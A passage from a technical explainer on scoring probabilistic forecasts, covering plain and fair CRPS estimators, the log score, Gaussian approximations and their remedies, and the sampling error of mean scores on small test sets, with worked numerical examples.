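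Suppose a weather model gives four draws, 18, 19, 21 and 24 °C, and the outcome is 23 °C. The draws are 5, 4, 2 and 1 degrees from the outcome, with a mean distance of 3. The six pairs of draws differ by 1, 3, 6, 2, 5 and 3 degrees, for a total of 20. The plain estimate averages these differences over all m² = 16 ordered pairs, including each draw paired with itself. Each pair of different draws is counted twice, so the average is 40/16 = 2.5, and the estimate is 3 − 2.5/2 = 1.75 °C.

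The area gives the same answer. The curve is a staircase that rises by a quarter at each draw:

| Interval (°C) | Gap | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 19 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 19 to 21 | 0.50 | 0.5000 |
| 21 to 23 | 0.75 | 1.1250 |
| 23 to 24 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The last column adds up to 1.75. With 1,000 draws there are a million ordered pairs, but we don't have to visit them all if we sort the draws first. Jordan and colleagues' software does this, which reduces the work from order m² to order m log m.

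#### Why the plain estimate is too high

The plain estimate is exactly right for the staircase. It is biased if the draws only stand in for a smoother distribution behind them. Let d be the average distance between two independent draws from a correct prediction. The outcome is then like one more draw, so its average distance from the draws is also d, and the exact expected CRPS is d − d/2 = d/2. But m of the m² ordered pairs match a draw with itself and have distance zero, so the average over all pairs is only d(m − 1)/m. The expected plain estimate is

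d − d(m − 1)/(2m) = (d/2) × (m + 1)/m.

A correct prediction's score is on average 25% too high with four draws, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty. Adding test outcomes doesn't reduce this bias, because it is the same for each outcome.

The plain estimate from m draws adds d/(2m) to the CRPS on average, where d is the average distance between two draws from the prediction. This holds whether or not the prediction is accurate, so wide predictions are penalized more than narrow ones. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that this rewards overconfidence. With few draws, the effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking.

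| Forecaster | Exact expected CRPS | Plain estimate, 4 draws | Plain estimate, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.564 | 0.705 | 0.575 |
| B (biased) | 0.634 | 0.775 | 0.645 |
| C (overconfident) | 0.610 | 0.680 | 0.616 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.678 |

C beats A in expectation with four to six draws, but A does better from seven draws on. A forecaster who knew the true distribution and wanted the best plain score from four draws would state a standard deviation of 0.63 instead of 1. With fifty draws, the best choice would be 0.96.

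#### The fair estimate

Leaving out the pairs that match a draw with itself and dividing by m(m − 1) instead of m² removes the bias, because the average distance between two different draws is d whatever m is. In the example, this average becomes 40/12 = 3.33, and the fair estimate is 3 − 3.33/2 = 1.33 °C. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived the expected effect of the number of draws on the CRPS and estimators for it.

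The factor of ½ is needed if the sum includes each pair in both orders and is not needed if it includes each pair once, so it is worth checking how a formula counts pairs before copying it. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair estimate so that scores don't depend on the number of draws, and prints the formula without the ½.

The fair estimate also has a weakness, because it can fail to penalize a single stray draw. At a threshold below the outcome with j of the m draws at or below it, the penalty is j²/m² in the plain estimate and j(j − 1)/[m(m − 1)] in the fair one, which is zero when j is 1. The same holds above the outcome, where j counts the draws above the threshold. For example, if the outcome is 23 and the draws are 23, 23, 23 and 40, the plain estimate is 1.06 but the fair estimate is exactly 0. The fair estimate would still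 be 0 if the last draw were 400.

This matters most when developers train a model to minimise the score, because training then does nothing to move the stray draw closer to the outcome. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a weather model trained this way, introduced an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the two estimates with most of the weight, α, on the fair one. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) writes this average as a single formula, which multiplies the fair estimate's second term by 1 − (1 − α)/m. With α = 0.95, the four draws above would score 0.053 instead of 0, so moving the stray draw closer would again improve the score.

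#### Which estimate to report

The choice depends on what the user receives. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* argues that people who must make decisions from the draws alone should score the draws as they are, and the package does this by default. If the draws are only a way of computing with an underlying distribution, the fair estimate is the right one, but it requires independent draws from a single distribution. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) keeps the plain estimate partly because the model's draws come from several separately trained copies and so don't meet this condition. It adds that the two estimates differ little with around 50 draws. Draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo usually don't meet the condition either, because they are correlated, so the fair estimate's correction is only approximate unless the analyst thins the chain enough.

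A comparison should use the same estimator for both models, and preferably the same number of draws. Under the plain estimate, a correct model with 10 draws scores about 9% worse than the same model with 100.

Neither estimate measures whether predictions for several outcomes are consistent with each other. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Scan-Parallel Variational Inference for event-driven Latent Jump Models*, predict a household's electricity use minute by minute. They note that a model could predict each minute correctly on its own and still produce incoherent paths, so they also sum each simulated path over the half hour and compute the CRPS of the total.

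### When the forecast with less probability wins

Du's main objection is that the CRPS can give a better score to the forecast that gave the outcome less probability, or none at all. Du's example uses two forecasts with the same two-peaked shape but different centres. In a simplified version, each peak is flat and one unit wide and holds half the probability. The first forecast's peaks are centred at −1 and 1, and the second's at 0 and 2. The outcome is 0.

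| Forecast | Density at the outcome | Average distance to the outcome | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at −1 and 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.417 |
| Peaks at 0 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.542 |

The forecast that ruled the outcome out gets the better CRPS. Its log score is minus infinity, while the other's is −0.69.

The slope of the CRPS with respect to the outcome y is 2F(y) − 1, which is zero at the forecast's median. A forecast therefore gets its best possible CRPS when the outcome falls on its median, even if it gave no probability to values there. The log score is best at the mode, where the density is highest. Du gives the example of a modeller tuning the centre of a two-peaked forecast when all the outcomes fall very close to 0. Tuning by CRPS would put the centre at 0, leaving the outcomes in the empty space between the peaks. Du calls a scoring rule "implausible" if a forecast can give the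 outcome arbitrarily many times more density than another forecast does and still score worse, which can happen with the CRPS but not with the log score.

Du argues that the example refutes the usual defense of the CRPS, which is that near misses should earn credit and that the CRPS gives credit for high probability near the outcome. The second forecast put half of its probability within half a unit of the outcome, while the first put none there. Du traces the claim to a 1970 proof by Staël von Holstein, which used a restrictive definition of when one forecast is further from the outcome than another. Staël von Holstein noted that the result fails under a different definition.

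Du is right about the usual wording, but a more careful defence of the CRPS still holds. The two forecasts have the same shape, so their spread terms cancel and the CRPS ranks them only by average distance from the outcome. The first forecast put all of its probability about one unit from the outcome, while the second put half very close to it and half about two units away. The first was therefore slightly better on this occasion for someone whose losses grow in proportion to distance, but much worse for someone who needed to know whether values near 0 were possible. The example also depends on both forecasts being wrong about where outcomes fall. If outcomes came from the second forecast's distribution, that forecast would have the better expected CRPS. The objection is therefore most serious for multimodal predictions from models that fit badly, and in those cases it seems sensible to follow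 Du's advice and always report the log score as well.

Du also shows that the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently when the outcome is rescaled non-linearly. Wind power, for example, depends on the cube of wind speed. In one of Du's examples, when the wind speed is between 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other has the better CRPS for speed cubed, although cubing doesn't change the information in either forecast. The difference between the two forecasts' log scores is the same on both scales.

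The threshold form explains this. Cubing leaves the Brier penalty at each threshold unchanged but changes the distances between thresholds. The stretch from 5 to 6 becomes 91 units long and the stretch from 11 to 12 becomes 397, so high speeds count for more. An electricity company may want that, and if so it should score power. Analysts can also choose the weights directly with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap by a chosen function of x and remains proper. The function could, for example, count only thresholds above a flood level.

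### Outcomes with large spread dominate the average

A correct prediction that is ten times as wide has an expected CRPS ten times as large. Suppose a test set has ten outcomes, nine with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 10. If every prediction is correct, the last one accounts for 53% of the expected total CRPS.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that this also distorts comparisons between models. They take two Gaussian outcomes with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and vary the errors in the predictions. The same relative error affects the average CRPS much more for the outcome with the larger standard deviation, but affects the average log score equally for both.

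For a numerical version of their example, suppose one model predicts twice the correct standard deviation for the first outcome and predicts the second correctly. Another model predicts the first correctly, but its standard deviation for the second is 30% too large. The table gives the expected loss from each error, relative to a correct prediction for that outcome.

| Fault | CRPS | Log score (nats) | Scaled CRPS |
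|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 stated instead of 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.137 |
| 1.3 stated instead of 1 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The CRPS slightly prefers the model that doubled a standard deviation, and the log score strongly prefers the other.

The last column is Bolin and Wallin's own proposal. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

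The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the prediction's own spread, so a large miss is penalised less if the predicted spread was wide. The logarithm penalises wide spreads, since otherwise a forecaster could improve the score by stating an enormous one. For the four draws above, the plain averages are 3 and 2.5, so the score is 1.2 + 0.46 = 1.66. The rule is strictly proper, and Bolin and Wallin prove that it is "locally scale invariant", meaning that a small error proportional to the true spread receives the same penalty whatever that spread is. Standardising the mean CRPS by dividing it by a reference model's score generally makes it improper.

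Their simulations suggest that the difference matters for model choice. In one, they generated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and counted how often each rule preferred the correct model to models with the wrong noise level. The scaled CRPS and the log score performed virtually identically, and the CRPS did considerably worse. The CRPS also picked the correct model less often in a spatial simulation with 100 observations. All three rules would find the correct model with unlimited data, but the CRPS needs more outcomes to do so here.

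Bolin and Wallin found the same imbalance in real data on daily pedestrian counts for 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing about 20 of the segments with the highest predicted counts halved the mean CRPS but changed the mean scaled CRPS much less.

#### Outliers

Unlike a large predicted spread, an outlier can't be identified from the prediction alone. For a Gaussian prediction, the log penalty grows with the square of the distance to the outcome, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance. When the noise in the four-forecaster example was 2.5, C's log score was 8.69 nats worse than A's, and its CRPS was 2.22 compared with 1.94 for A. The CRPS's advantage depends on the Gaussian shape, however. With a Laplace prediction, which has heavier tails, the log penalty also grows in proportion to distance.

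Linear growth can still let one outcome decide a comparison. In another of Bolin and Wallin's examples, two models predict two outcomes, 0 and 0.5. Both models centre their first prediction on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Both centre their second prediction near 5, so both miss badly. The first model's CRPS values are 0.002 and 4.05, and the second model's are 0.02 and 3.92. The second model has the better average because its miss was slightly smaller, even though the first model was ten times sharper on the outcome that both got right. The log score also ranks the second model higher, by a small margin, but the scaled CRPS ranks the first model higher.

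The scaled CRPS grows just as fast with distance as the ordinary one, so it offers no general protection against outliers. Bolin and Wallin propose a robust CRPS to provide this protection. It treats all distances above a chosen limit as equal to the limit, and it is still proper. When they added one outlier to the spatial simulation, the wrong model was selected more often under every rule, but the robust versions were affected less. The limit is in the units of the outcome, so it has no effect on an outcome that is extreme only relative to a very narrow prediction.

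#### When the imbalance is useful

Bolin and Wallin don't recommend scale invariance everywhere. If the outcomes are cases of a disease in counties of different sizes, a scale-invariant rule removes the weighting by population, so each person in a small county counts for more. A health service planning hospital beds would probably prefer the ordinary CRPS, because an error of 100 patients matters about as much wherever it happens. The scaled CRPS suits a test set that mixes quantities of very different sizes that should count equally. It can't score a single-valued guess, or a forecast whose draws all happen to be equal, because the formula divides by the spread, which is then zero.

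## What assuming a Gaussian prediction does to both scores

Neither score requires a Gaussian prediction, since a density or a cumulative distribution can have any shape. People computing the score usually assume a Gaussian because they have too little information about the prediction, or have thrown some away.

Many models report only a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, describe this as the typical design for neural networks that forecast time series. Two numbers don't determine a distribution, so the analyst has to assume a shape, nearly always a Gaussian. Other models produce random draws, and the analyst scores the Gaussian that has the draws' mean and standard deviation. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, found this approach in much of the existing work. Software may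 also do it automatically. Jordan and colleagues warn that Model Evaluation Tools, a package for checking weather forecasts, used a Gaussian approximation when it computed CRPS from draws.

### The two formulas

For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z be the standardised error, (y − μ)/σ. The log score is

ln p(y) = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − z²/2,

where the first term is a constant, −0.919. The second term penalises wide predictions and the third penalises misses.

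The CRPS formula is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, derive it from the distance form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|. A draw X from the prediction is μ + σZ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw, so E|X − y| = σ E|Z − z|. The average distance from Z to z splits into draws below z and draws above it:

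E|Z − z| = ∫ (z − t) φ(t) dt over t < z, plus ∫ (t − z) φ(t) dt over t > z.

The integral of tφ(t) is −φ(t), so the lower part is zΦ(z) + φ(z) and the upper part is φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)). Their sum is z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z). For the spread term, X − X′ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√2, so its mean absolute value is 2σ/√π. Half of that, σ/√π, gives the last term of the formula.

The temperature model has mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, so an outcome of 23 °C gives z = 1.5. The bracket is 1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564 = 0.994, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of 2 °C gives 1.99 °C, the same CRPS found earlier from the area.

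### How the penalties grow with a miss

| Size of the miss (z) | Log penalty, z²/2 (nats) | CRPS, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 18 | 5.44 |

Once the error exceeds about two standard deviations, each further standard deviation adds almost exactly σ to the CRPS, but adds more to the log penalty than the one before. For a Gaussian, the log penalty grows quadratically with the error, not "exponentially" as Zheng and Sun write.

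The difference matters most when someone uses the scores to choose a standard deviation. Suppose a model makes ten errors, all of size 1, and the modeller wants a single σ for all its predictions. The best σ is 1 under the log score and 1.20 under the CRPS. If one of the ten errors is 6 instead, the best σ under the log score, which is the root mean squared error, rises to 2.12, more than doubling the stated uncertainty of every prediction. The best σ under the CRPS rises only to 1.44.

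Brunzema and colleagues explain this by how fast each score changes as the predicted mean moves. When the mean moves by one unit, the CRPS changes by at most one unit, however large the miss. The log score changes at a rate of z/σ, which has no limit. They trained neural networks to predict 18 simulated physical systems many steps ahead, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Training with the log score broke down on all 13 chaotic systems, while training with the CRPS stayed stable on all 18 systems. On the five systems where both methods trained successfully, their results were statistically indistinguishable. However, the CRPS-trained networks were sometimes overconfident.

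### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

A third rule makes clear what a Gaussian log score measures. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which dates from 1999, uses only the mean and variance of a prediction:

DSS = ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

A lower Dawid–Sebastiani score (DSS) is better. For a Gaussian prediction, the log score is −½(ln 2π + DSS), so the two rules always rank Gaussian predictions identically. Krüger and colleagues point out that when models produce draws, fitting a Gaussian to the draws and computing its log score gives the same ranking as applying the DSS to the draws themselves.

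This is more reassuring than it sounds. If the outcomes have true mean M and true variance V, the expected score is

ln σ² + [V + (μ − M)²]/σ²,

which is lowest when μ = M and σ² = V, whatever the shape of the true distribution. The rule is therefore proper, and a model can't gain by distorting its mean or variance. It is not strictly proper, because a two-peaked prediction and a bell curve with the same mean and variance get the same score on every outcome.

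Unlike the Gaussian log score, the Gaussian CRPS can favor a misstated standard deviation when the outcomes aren't Gaussian. Suppose the outcomes have a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1, and a forecaster who knows this can report only a mean and a standard deviation. The forecaster does best under the Gaussian log score by stating the true standard deviation, but under the Gaussian CRPS by stating 0.84. So if the Gaussian is assumed only for convenience, the log score is safer for checking the stated variance, even though it is more sensitive to outliers.

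### Why the rules disagree about the four forecasters

The noise in the four-forecaster example is Gaussian, so the formulas apply exactly and any disagreement between the two scores comes from the scoring rules. The table splits each expected score into its parts.

| Forecaster | ln σ | Mean z²/2 | Log predictive likelihood | Mean distance to the outcome | σ/√π | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
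| A (correct) | 0 | 0.500 | −1.419 | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| B (biased) | 0 | 0.625 | −1.544 | 1.198 | 0.564 | 0.634 |
| C (overconfident) | −0.693 | 2.000 | −2.226 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.693 | 0.125 | −1.737 | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 |

The log score is −0.919 minus the first two columns of numbers, and the CRPS is the mean distance minus σ/√π. Both rules put A first, as any strictly proper rule must. After that the log score ranks them B, D, C and the CRPS ranks them C, B, D. (These are expected scores, and a small test set can easily produce a different order.)

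C's narrow predictions gain 0.693 nats from their width but lose an extra 1.5 nats from the penalty for error, because halving σ quadruples z². Under the CRPS, C's draws lie closer to the outcome than A's, which offsets much of the disadvantage of a smaller spread term.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS always favours a prediction that is too narrow over one that is too wide by the same factor. The expected excess CRPS is ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx, which doesn't change if the prediction F and the truth G swap places. C predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 when the truth is 1, so its excess is the same as that of a forecaster who predicts 1 when the truth is 0.5. Doubling all the values in that second case doubles the excess and gives D's case, a prediction of 2 when the truth is 1.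 D's excess is therefore twice C's (0.092 compared with 0.046). The argument works for any shape of distribution and any factor.

For the log score, changing the units doesn't change the excess, but swapping the prediction and the truth does. With Gaussians, the excess is smaller when the prediction is the wider of the two, as the scores of C and D show. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same for exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions. The reverse holds for the inverse gamma distribution, and for the Cauchy distribution the excess is the same either way.

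Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, write that the CRPS "does not distinguish" between overconfidence and underconfidence, citing Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*. Machete compared two predictions, one made by adding an error to the true density and the other by subtracting the same error. Their gaps from the true cumulative curve are equal and opposite, so squaring the gaps makes the scores equal. Halving and doubling a standard deviation don't produce equal and opposite gaps, so Machete's result doesn't apply to them.

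The answer also depends on how the size of an error is measured. If the true standard deviation is 1, predictions of 0.5 and 1.5 are both wrong by 0.5, but the narrow one has the larger excess CRPS, 0.046 compared with 0.028. So the CRPS does penalise overconfidence, but far less heavily than the log score does.

#### What to conclude about an overconfident model

C's expected CRPS is only 8% worse than A's, although its 90% intervals contain just 59% of outcomes. A good CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated uncertainty is right. Anyone relying on the intervals should check the log score and how often the intervals contain the outcome. If a model does well on CRPS but badly on the log score, the first thing to suspect is that its predictions are too narrow, and then that there is a single outlier.

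The choice of rule matters much less for small errors in the stated standard deviation than for large ones. If the standard deviation is wrong by a factor of 1.1, the log score penalises the narrow prediction about 14% more than the wide one, while the CRPS penalises the wide one 10% more.

The log score and the CRPS can rank real forecasts differently. Buchweitz and colleagues compared the two scores' rankings of leading entrants in a retail forecasting competition and in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of deaths. Entrants with relatively wide predictions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS, and the reverse held for those with narrow predictions. In the Covid-19 rankings, one model was sixth by log score and second by CRPS, and another was fourth by log score and eighth by CRPS. The hub's own combined forecast came first under both.

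In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) found similar conflicts among a wider set of measures that includes both scores. They warn that researchers could pick whichever measure makes their method look successful. Choosing the scores before seeing the results prevents this.

### When the outcomes are not Gaussian

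When a Gaussian is assumed, a bad score can mean that the model's prediction is wrong, or that the prediction is right but a Gaussian summarizes it poorly. If the model supplies draws or a full density, an analyst can separate these causes by scoring the original prediction as well as the Gaussian. This isn't possible when the model supplies only a mean and a standard deviation, because the Gaussian is then the only complete prediction to score.

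The table shows how much the Gaussian assumption alone worsens the scores. In each row, the model's predictive distribution is exactly right, and the analyst replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

| True distribution | Log score lost per outcome (nats) | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 0.07 | 1% |
| Exponential (skewed) | 0.42 | 5% |
| Two narrow peaks | 0.94 | 10% |

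Replacing a model's correct exponential prediction with a Gaussian worsens the log score by more than three times as much as B's bias, which worsens it by 0.125 nats.

#### Skewed outcomes

Waiting times are often skewed. Suppose the time until a bus arrives has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and a model predicts exactly that distribution. The standard deviation is also 10 minutes, and a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 16% probability to negative waiting times. If the bus comes after 1 minute, the log predictive likelihood is −2.40 for the exponential prediction and −3.63 for the Gaussian. If it comes after 40 minutes, the values are −6.30 and −7.72. The Gaussian gives too little density both to very short waits, which are common, and to very long ones.

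The fault here comes from imposing a Gaussian shape on the prediction. But if the model was built to output a Gaussian and its users will read intervals from it, the probability it gives to negative waiting times is part of the prediction they use, so it is fair for the score to count it.

#### Heavy tails

When the model's predictive distribution has heavy tails, assuming a Gaussian lowers the log score only slightly on average. The Gaussian fits reasonably well where most outcomes fall, but the occasional extreme outcome gets a very large penalty. A miss of five standard deviations scores 12.5 nats lower under a Gaussian than an outcome at the mean. If the model's own distribution allowed for occasional misses of that size, the penalty comes from the Gaussian assumption and not from the model's prediction. On a test set of ten outcomes, one such miss would lower the mean score by 1.25 nats,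 more than the whole gap between A and C.

The CRPS limits the damage, although outcomes with large spread still dominate its average, as Bolin and Wallin found.

#### Two peaks

A commuter is equally likely to catch a train or miss it. The journey takes about 20 minutes if they catch it and about 40 if they miss it, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in either case. Overall, the journey time has a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10.2 minutes.

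If the journey takes 21 minutes, the two-peaked prediction scores −2.43 and the Gaussian −3.63, so the Gaussian understates how good the prediction was. If the journey takes 30 minutes, the Gaussian gets its best possible score, −3.24, while the two-peaked prediction scores −14.11 because the model gave very little probability to times near 30 minutes. Assuming a Gaussian can therefore hide a bad prediction as well as penalise a good one, so a decent Gaussian score doesn't show that a model whose draws fall into two groups predicted well.

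#### Bounded outcomes

Suppose a model predicts an exam mark using a Gaussian with a mean of 97% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. This puts 16% of the probability above the maximum mark of 100%. Cutting the distribution off at 100% and rescaling the rest improves the log score of every possible mark by 0.17 nats. The impossible region has little effect on the CRPS. Moving all the probability above 100% to exactly 100% improves the CRPS by only 0.02 points, compared with a typical score of about 1.7 for this prediction.

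If the model's draws never exceed 100, the wasted probability comes entirely from the Gaussian assumption. If some of them do, the model itself predicts values above the limit. Cutting off the distribution at 100 also lowers the predicted mean from 97 to 96.1.

#### Rounded outcomes

Rounded data can give a model a poor log score even when its belief is accurate and a Gaussian represents that belief well. Suppose the true temperature is 20.4 °C and the thermometer reports 20. One model predicted a mean of 20.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another predicted the same mean with a standard deviation of 1. The log density at the reported value is −6.62 for the first model and −1.00 for the second. The first model scores more than five nats lower because it was confident in the correct decimal, which the thermometer rounded away.

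A reading of 20 means the value was between 19.5 and 20.5. The precise model gave that interval a probability of 0.84 and the vague one gave it 0.36, so their log scores should be −0.17 and −1.03. The CRPS at the reported value also favours the vague model, but only slightly (0.30 against 0.34 for the precise model). Rounding has little effect when the predicted standard deviations are larger than the rounding step, but it can determine which model scores better when they are much smaller.

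### Remedies and what they cost

#### A different family of distributions

The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. If both distributions have standard deviation 1, a miss of five standard deviations scores −13.42 under the Gaussian and −7.14 under a Student-t with four degrees of freedom. The Student-t scores slightly lower for an ordinary miss of one standard deviation, −1.65 instead of −1.42.

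Using this Student-t when the outcomes are Gaussian lowers the log predictive likelihood by an average of 0.04 nats per outcome, while using the Gaussian when they follow the Student-t lowers it by 0.08. The Student-t is therefore the safer choice, but a model's reported mean and standard deviation do not determine the degrees of freedom. The analyst should choose them from training data, because choosing them to fit the test outcomes would inflate the model's score.

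Jordan and colleagues' software has ready formulas for both scores for Student-t, log-normal, gamma and beta distributions, mixtures of Gaussians, and Gaussians cut off at a limit. The beta distribution can cause problems near the boundary, even though it looks natural for percentages. With a mean of 97% and a standard deviation of 3 points, its density rises without limit as the mark approaches 100%, so a single perfect mark would give the model an infinitely good log score.

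#### Mixtures

A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions, so it can have two peaks, a long tail on one side, or both. A Bayesian model's prediction is often already a mixture, because it averages over parameter draws.

Krüger and colleagues tested this on simulated predictions with a known heavy-tailed shape, a Student-t with 14 degrees of freedom. The averaged densities came very close to the true distribution with few draws, but the Gaussian approximation did not converge to it however many draws they used. However, computing the exact CRPS of a mixture with m components takes on the order of m² calculations, compared with m for the log score. Using the mixture also requires access to the model's parameters, which an outside evaluator may not have.

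#### Density estimates from draws

When only the draws are available, analysts can estimate a density by placing a bump on each draw and averaging the bumps. This is a kernel density estimate, and the width of the bumps is its bandwidth. A common rule, which Krüger and colleagues used, sets the bandwidth to 1.06 s m^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the m draws.

With 1,000 draws of the commuter's journey time, the rule gives a bandwidth of 2.7 minutes. This is wider than the peaks, so it blurs each one from a standard deviation of 2 minutes to 3.4. The estimate therefore loses about 0.2 nats per outcome, still much less than the single Gaussian's 0.94. Scores in the tails remain sensitive to the bandwidth.

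In a simulation by Krüger and colleagues, computing the log score from a kernel estimate based on 20,000 draws gave a larger median error than averaging the densities from 50 parameter draws. When the parameters aren't available, it may be better to compute the CRPS directly from the draws.

#### Transforming the outcome

Skewed positive quantities often look more Gaussian after taking logarithms. A model can predict ln y with a Gaussian, but the resulting log score isn't comparable with that of a model that predicts y. The correction comes from the fact that a transformation stretches some intervals and squeezes others. If the model predicts g(y), then

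ln density of y = ln density of g(y) + ln |g′(y)|.

The last term is the Jacobian correction. For logarithms it is −ln y.

Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a repair time in minutes, with a mean of ln 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the repair takes 15 minutes. On the log scale the score is −0.55. The correction subtracts ln 15, or 2.71, so the score in minutes is −3.26. A second model that predicts minutes directly, with a mean of 11.3 and a standard deviation of 6.0, scores −2.90. Without the correction, the first model appears to score more than two nats higher, although it did slightly worse on this outcome.

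The CRPS has no such correction, so the analyst has to convert the prediction back to minutes, for example by exponentiating its draws, before computing the score. Exponentiating the mean log time isn't enough, because that gives the median repair time, which is 10 minutes in this example, rather than the mean, which is 11.3.

Percentages need a different transformation, such as ln [p/(1 − p)], where p is the percentage as a fraction. This maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. It fails for a mark of exactly 100%, because the result is infinite.

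#### Probabilities of intervals

For rounded and bounded outcomes, the cleanest remedy is to score the probability of everything that the record allows. With a Gaussian prediction and a record that means "between l and u", the log score becomes

ln [Φ((u − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ)].

When a record gives only a lower bound c, its log score is ln [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]. If exam marks are rounded to whole numbers, the analyst can treat a mark of 100 as "99.5 or more". The Gaussian with mean 97 and standard deviation 3 gives that event a probability of 0.20, so the score is −1.60. The 16% of probability that the Gaussian places above 100 now counts toward the score.

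This requires only the model's mean and standard deviation. However, the scores depend on how coarsely the records are rounded, because a wider interval contains more probability. Scores can therefore be compared between models tested on the same records, but not between test sets with different rounding.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to language models in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, without assuming a Gaussian. Their models write a number one digit at a time, starting with the most significant, so the probability that a three-digit number starts with 44 is the total probability of 440 to 449. An interval such as 237 to 684 splits into blocks of numbers that share leading digits, and the method finds its exact probability by following the digits of the two endpoints instead of adding up 448 separate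 probabilities.

Yan and colleagues compared this with two common shortcuts, discarding the imprecise records or replacing each one with a single representative number. In a simulation where only 10% of the training records were precise, they measured the squared gap between the predicted and true cumulative distributions. It was 0.0070 with interval probabilities, 0.0159 after discarding records and 0.0292 after replacing them. Replacement did worst because the models learned to put spikes of probability at the representative values.

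They also used 14,850 real laboratory measurements of how strongly chemical compounds block a heart protein, about 30% of which were recorded only as bounds. Training on interval probabilities improved the mean log score on new records by 0.41 nats over discarding the bounds and by 0.28 nats over replacing them. The gain came from the records that gave only a bound. On exact measurements, the model that discarded the bounds scored 0.07 nats higher. A mixture of five Gaussians trained on the same interval probabilities scored 0.66 nats below the digit-based model, so a flexible family of distributions doesn't guarantee a good fit.

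Training with interval probabilities took 7% to 47% longer than training with replacement. The method also assumes that the exact value affects which kind of record appears only by determining which records are true. If a laboratory wrote "more than 30" for most values near 50 but gave exact figures for most values near 31, the interval probability would not correctly reflect what the record implies, and the analyst would also have to model how the laboratory chooses what to record.

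## How much a mean score varies on a small test set

A has the best expected score under both rules. The mean score on a test set of ten outcomes is only an estimate of that expected score, and another ten outcomes from the same source would give a different estimate.

### The standard error of a mean score

Suppose a forecaster's score on one outcome has variance s², and the outcomes are independent. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total of n scores has variance ns². The mean is the total divided by n, so its variance is ns²/n² = s²/n. The square root of this variance, s/√n, is the standard error of the mean score, which measures how far the mean typically lies from the expected score.

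For A, the log score on one outcome is −0.919 − e²/2, where e is the noise in that outcome. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so e² has mean 1, e⁴ has mean 3, and the variance of e² is 3 − 1 = 2. Halving e² divides its variance by four, so the score has variance ½ and standard deviation 0.71 nats. The standard error of the mean score over n outcomes is 0.71/√n, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes. It is 0.32 nats with five outcomes, 0.22 with ten, 0.13 with thirty and 0.07 with a hundred.

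These numbers are large compared with the differences between the forecasters. B's expected score is only 0.125 nats below A's. In 90% of test sets of ten outcomes, A's mean score falls between −1.83 and −1.12, a range that includes the expected scores of both B (−1.54) and D (−1.74). Any of the three could easily get a mean of −1.7 on ten outcomes.

| Forecaster | Log score: standard deviation per outcome | Standard error, n = 10 | CRPS: standard deviation per outcome | Standard error, n = 10 |
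|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B (biased) | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| C (overconfident) | 2.83 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

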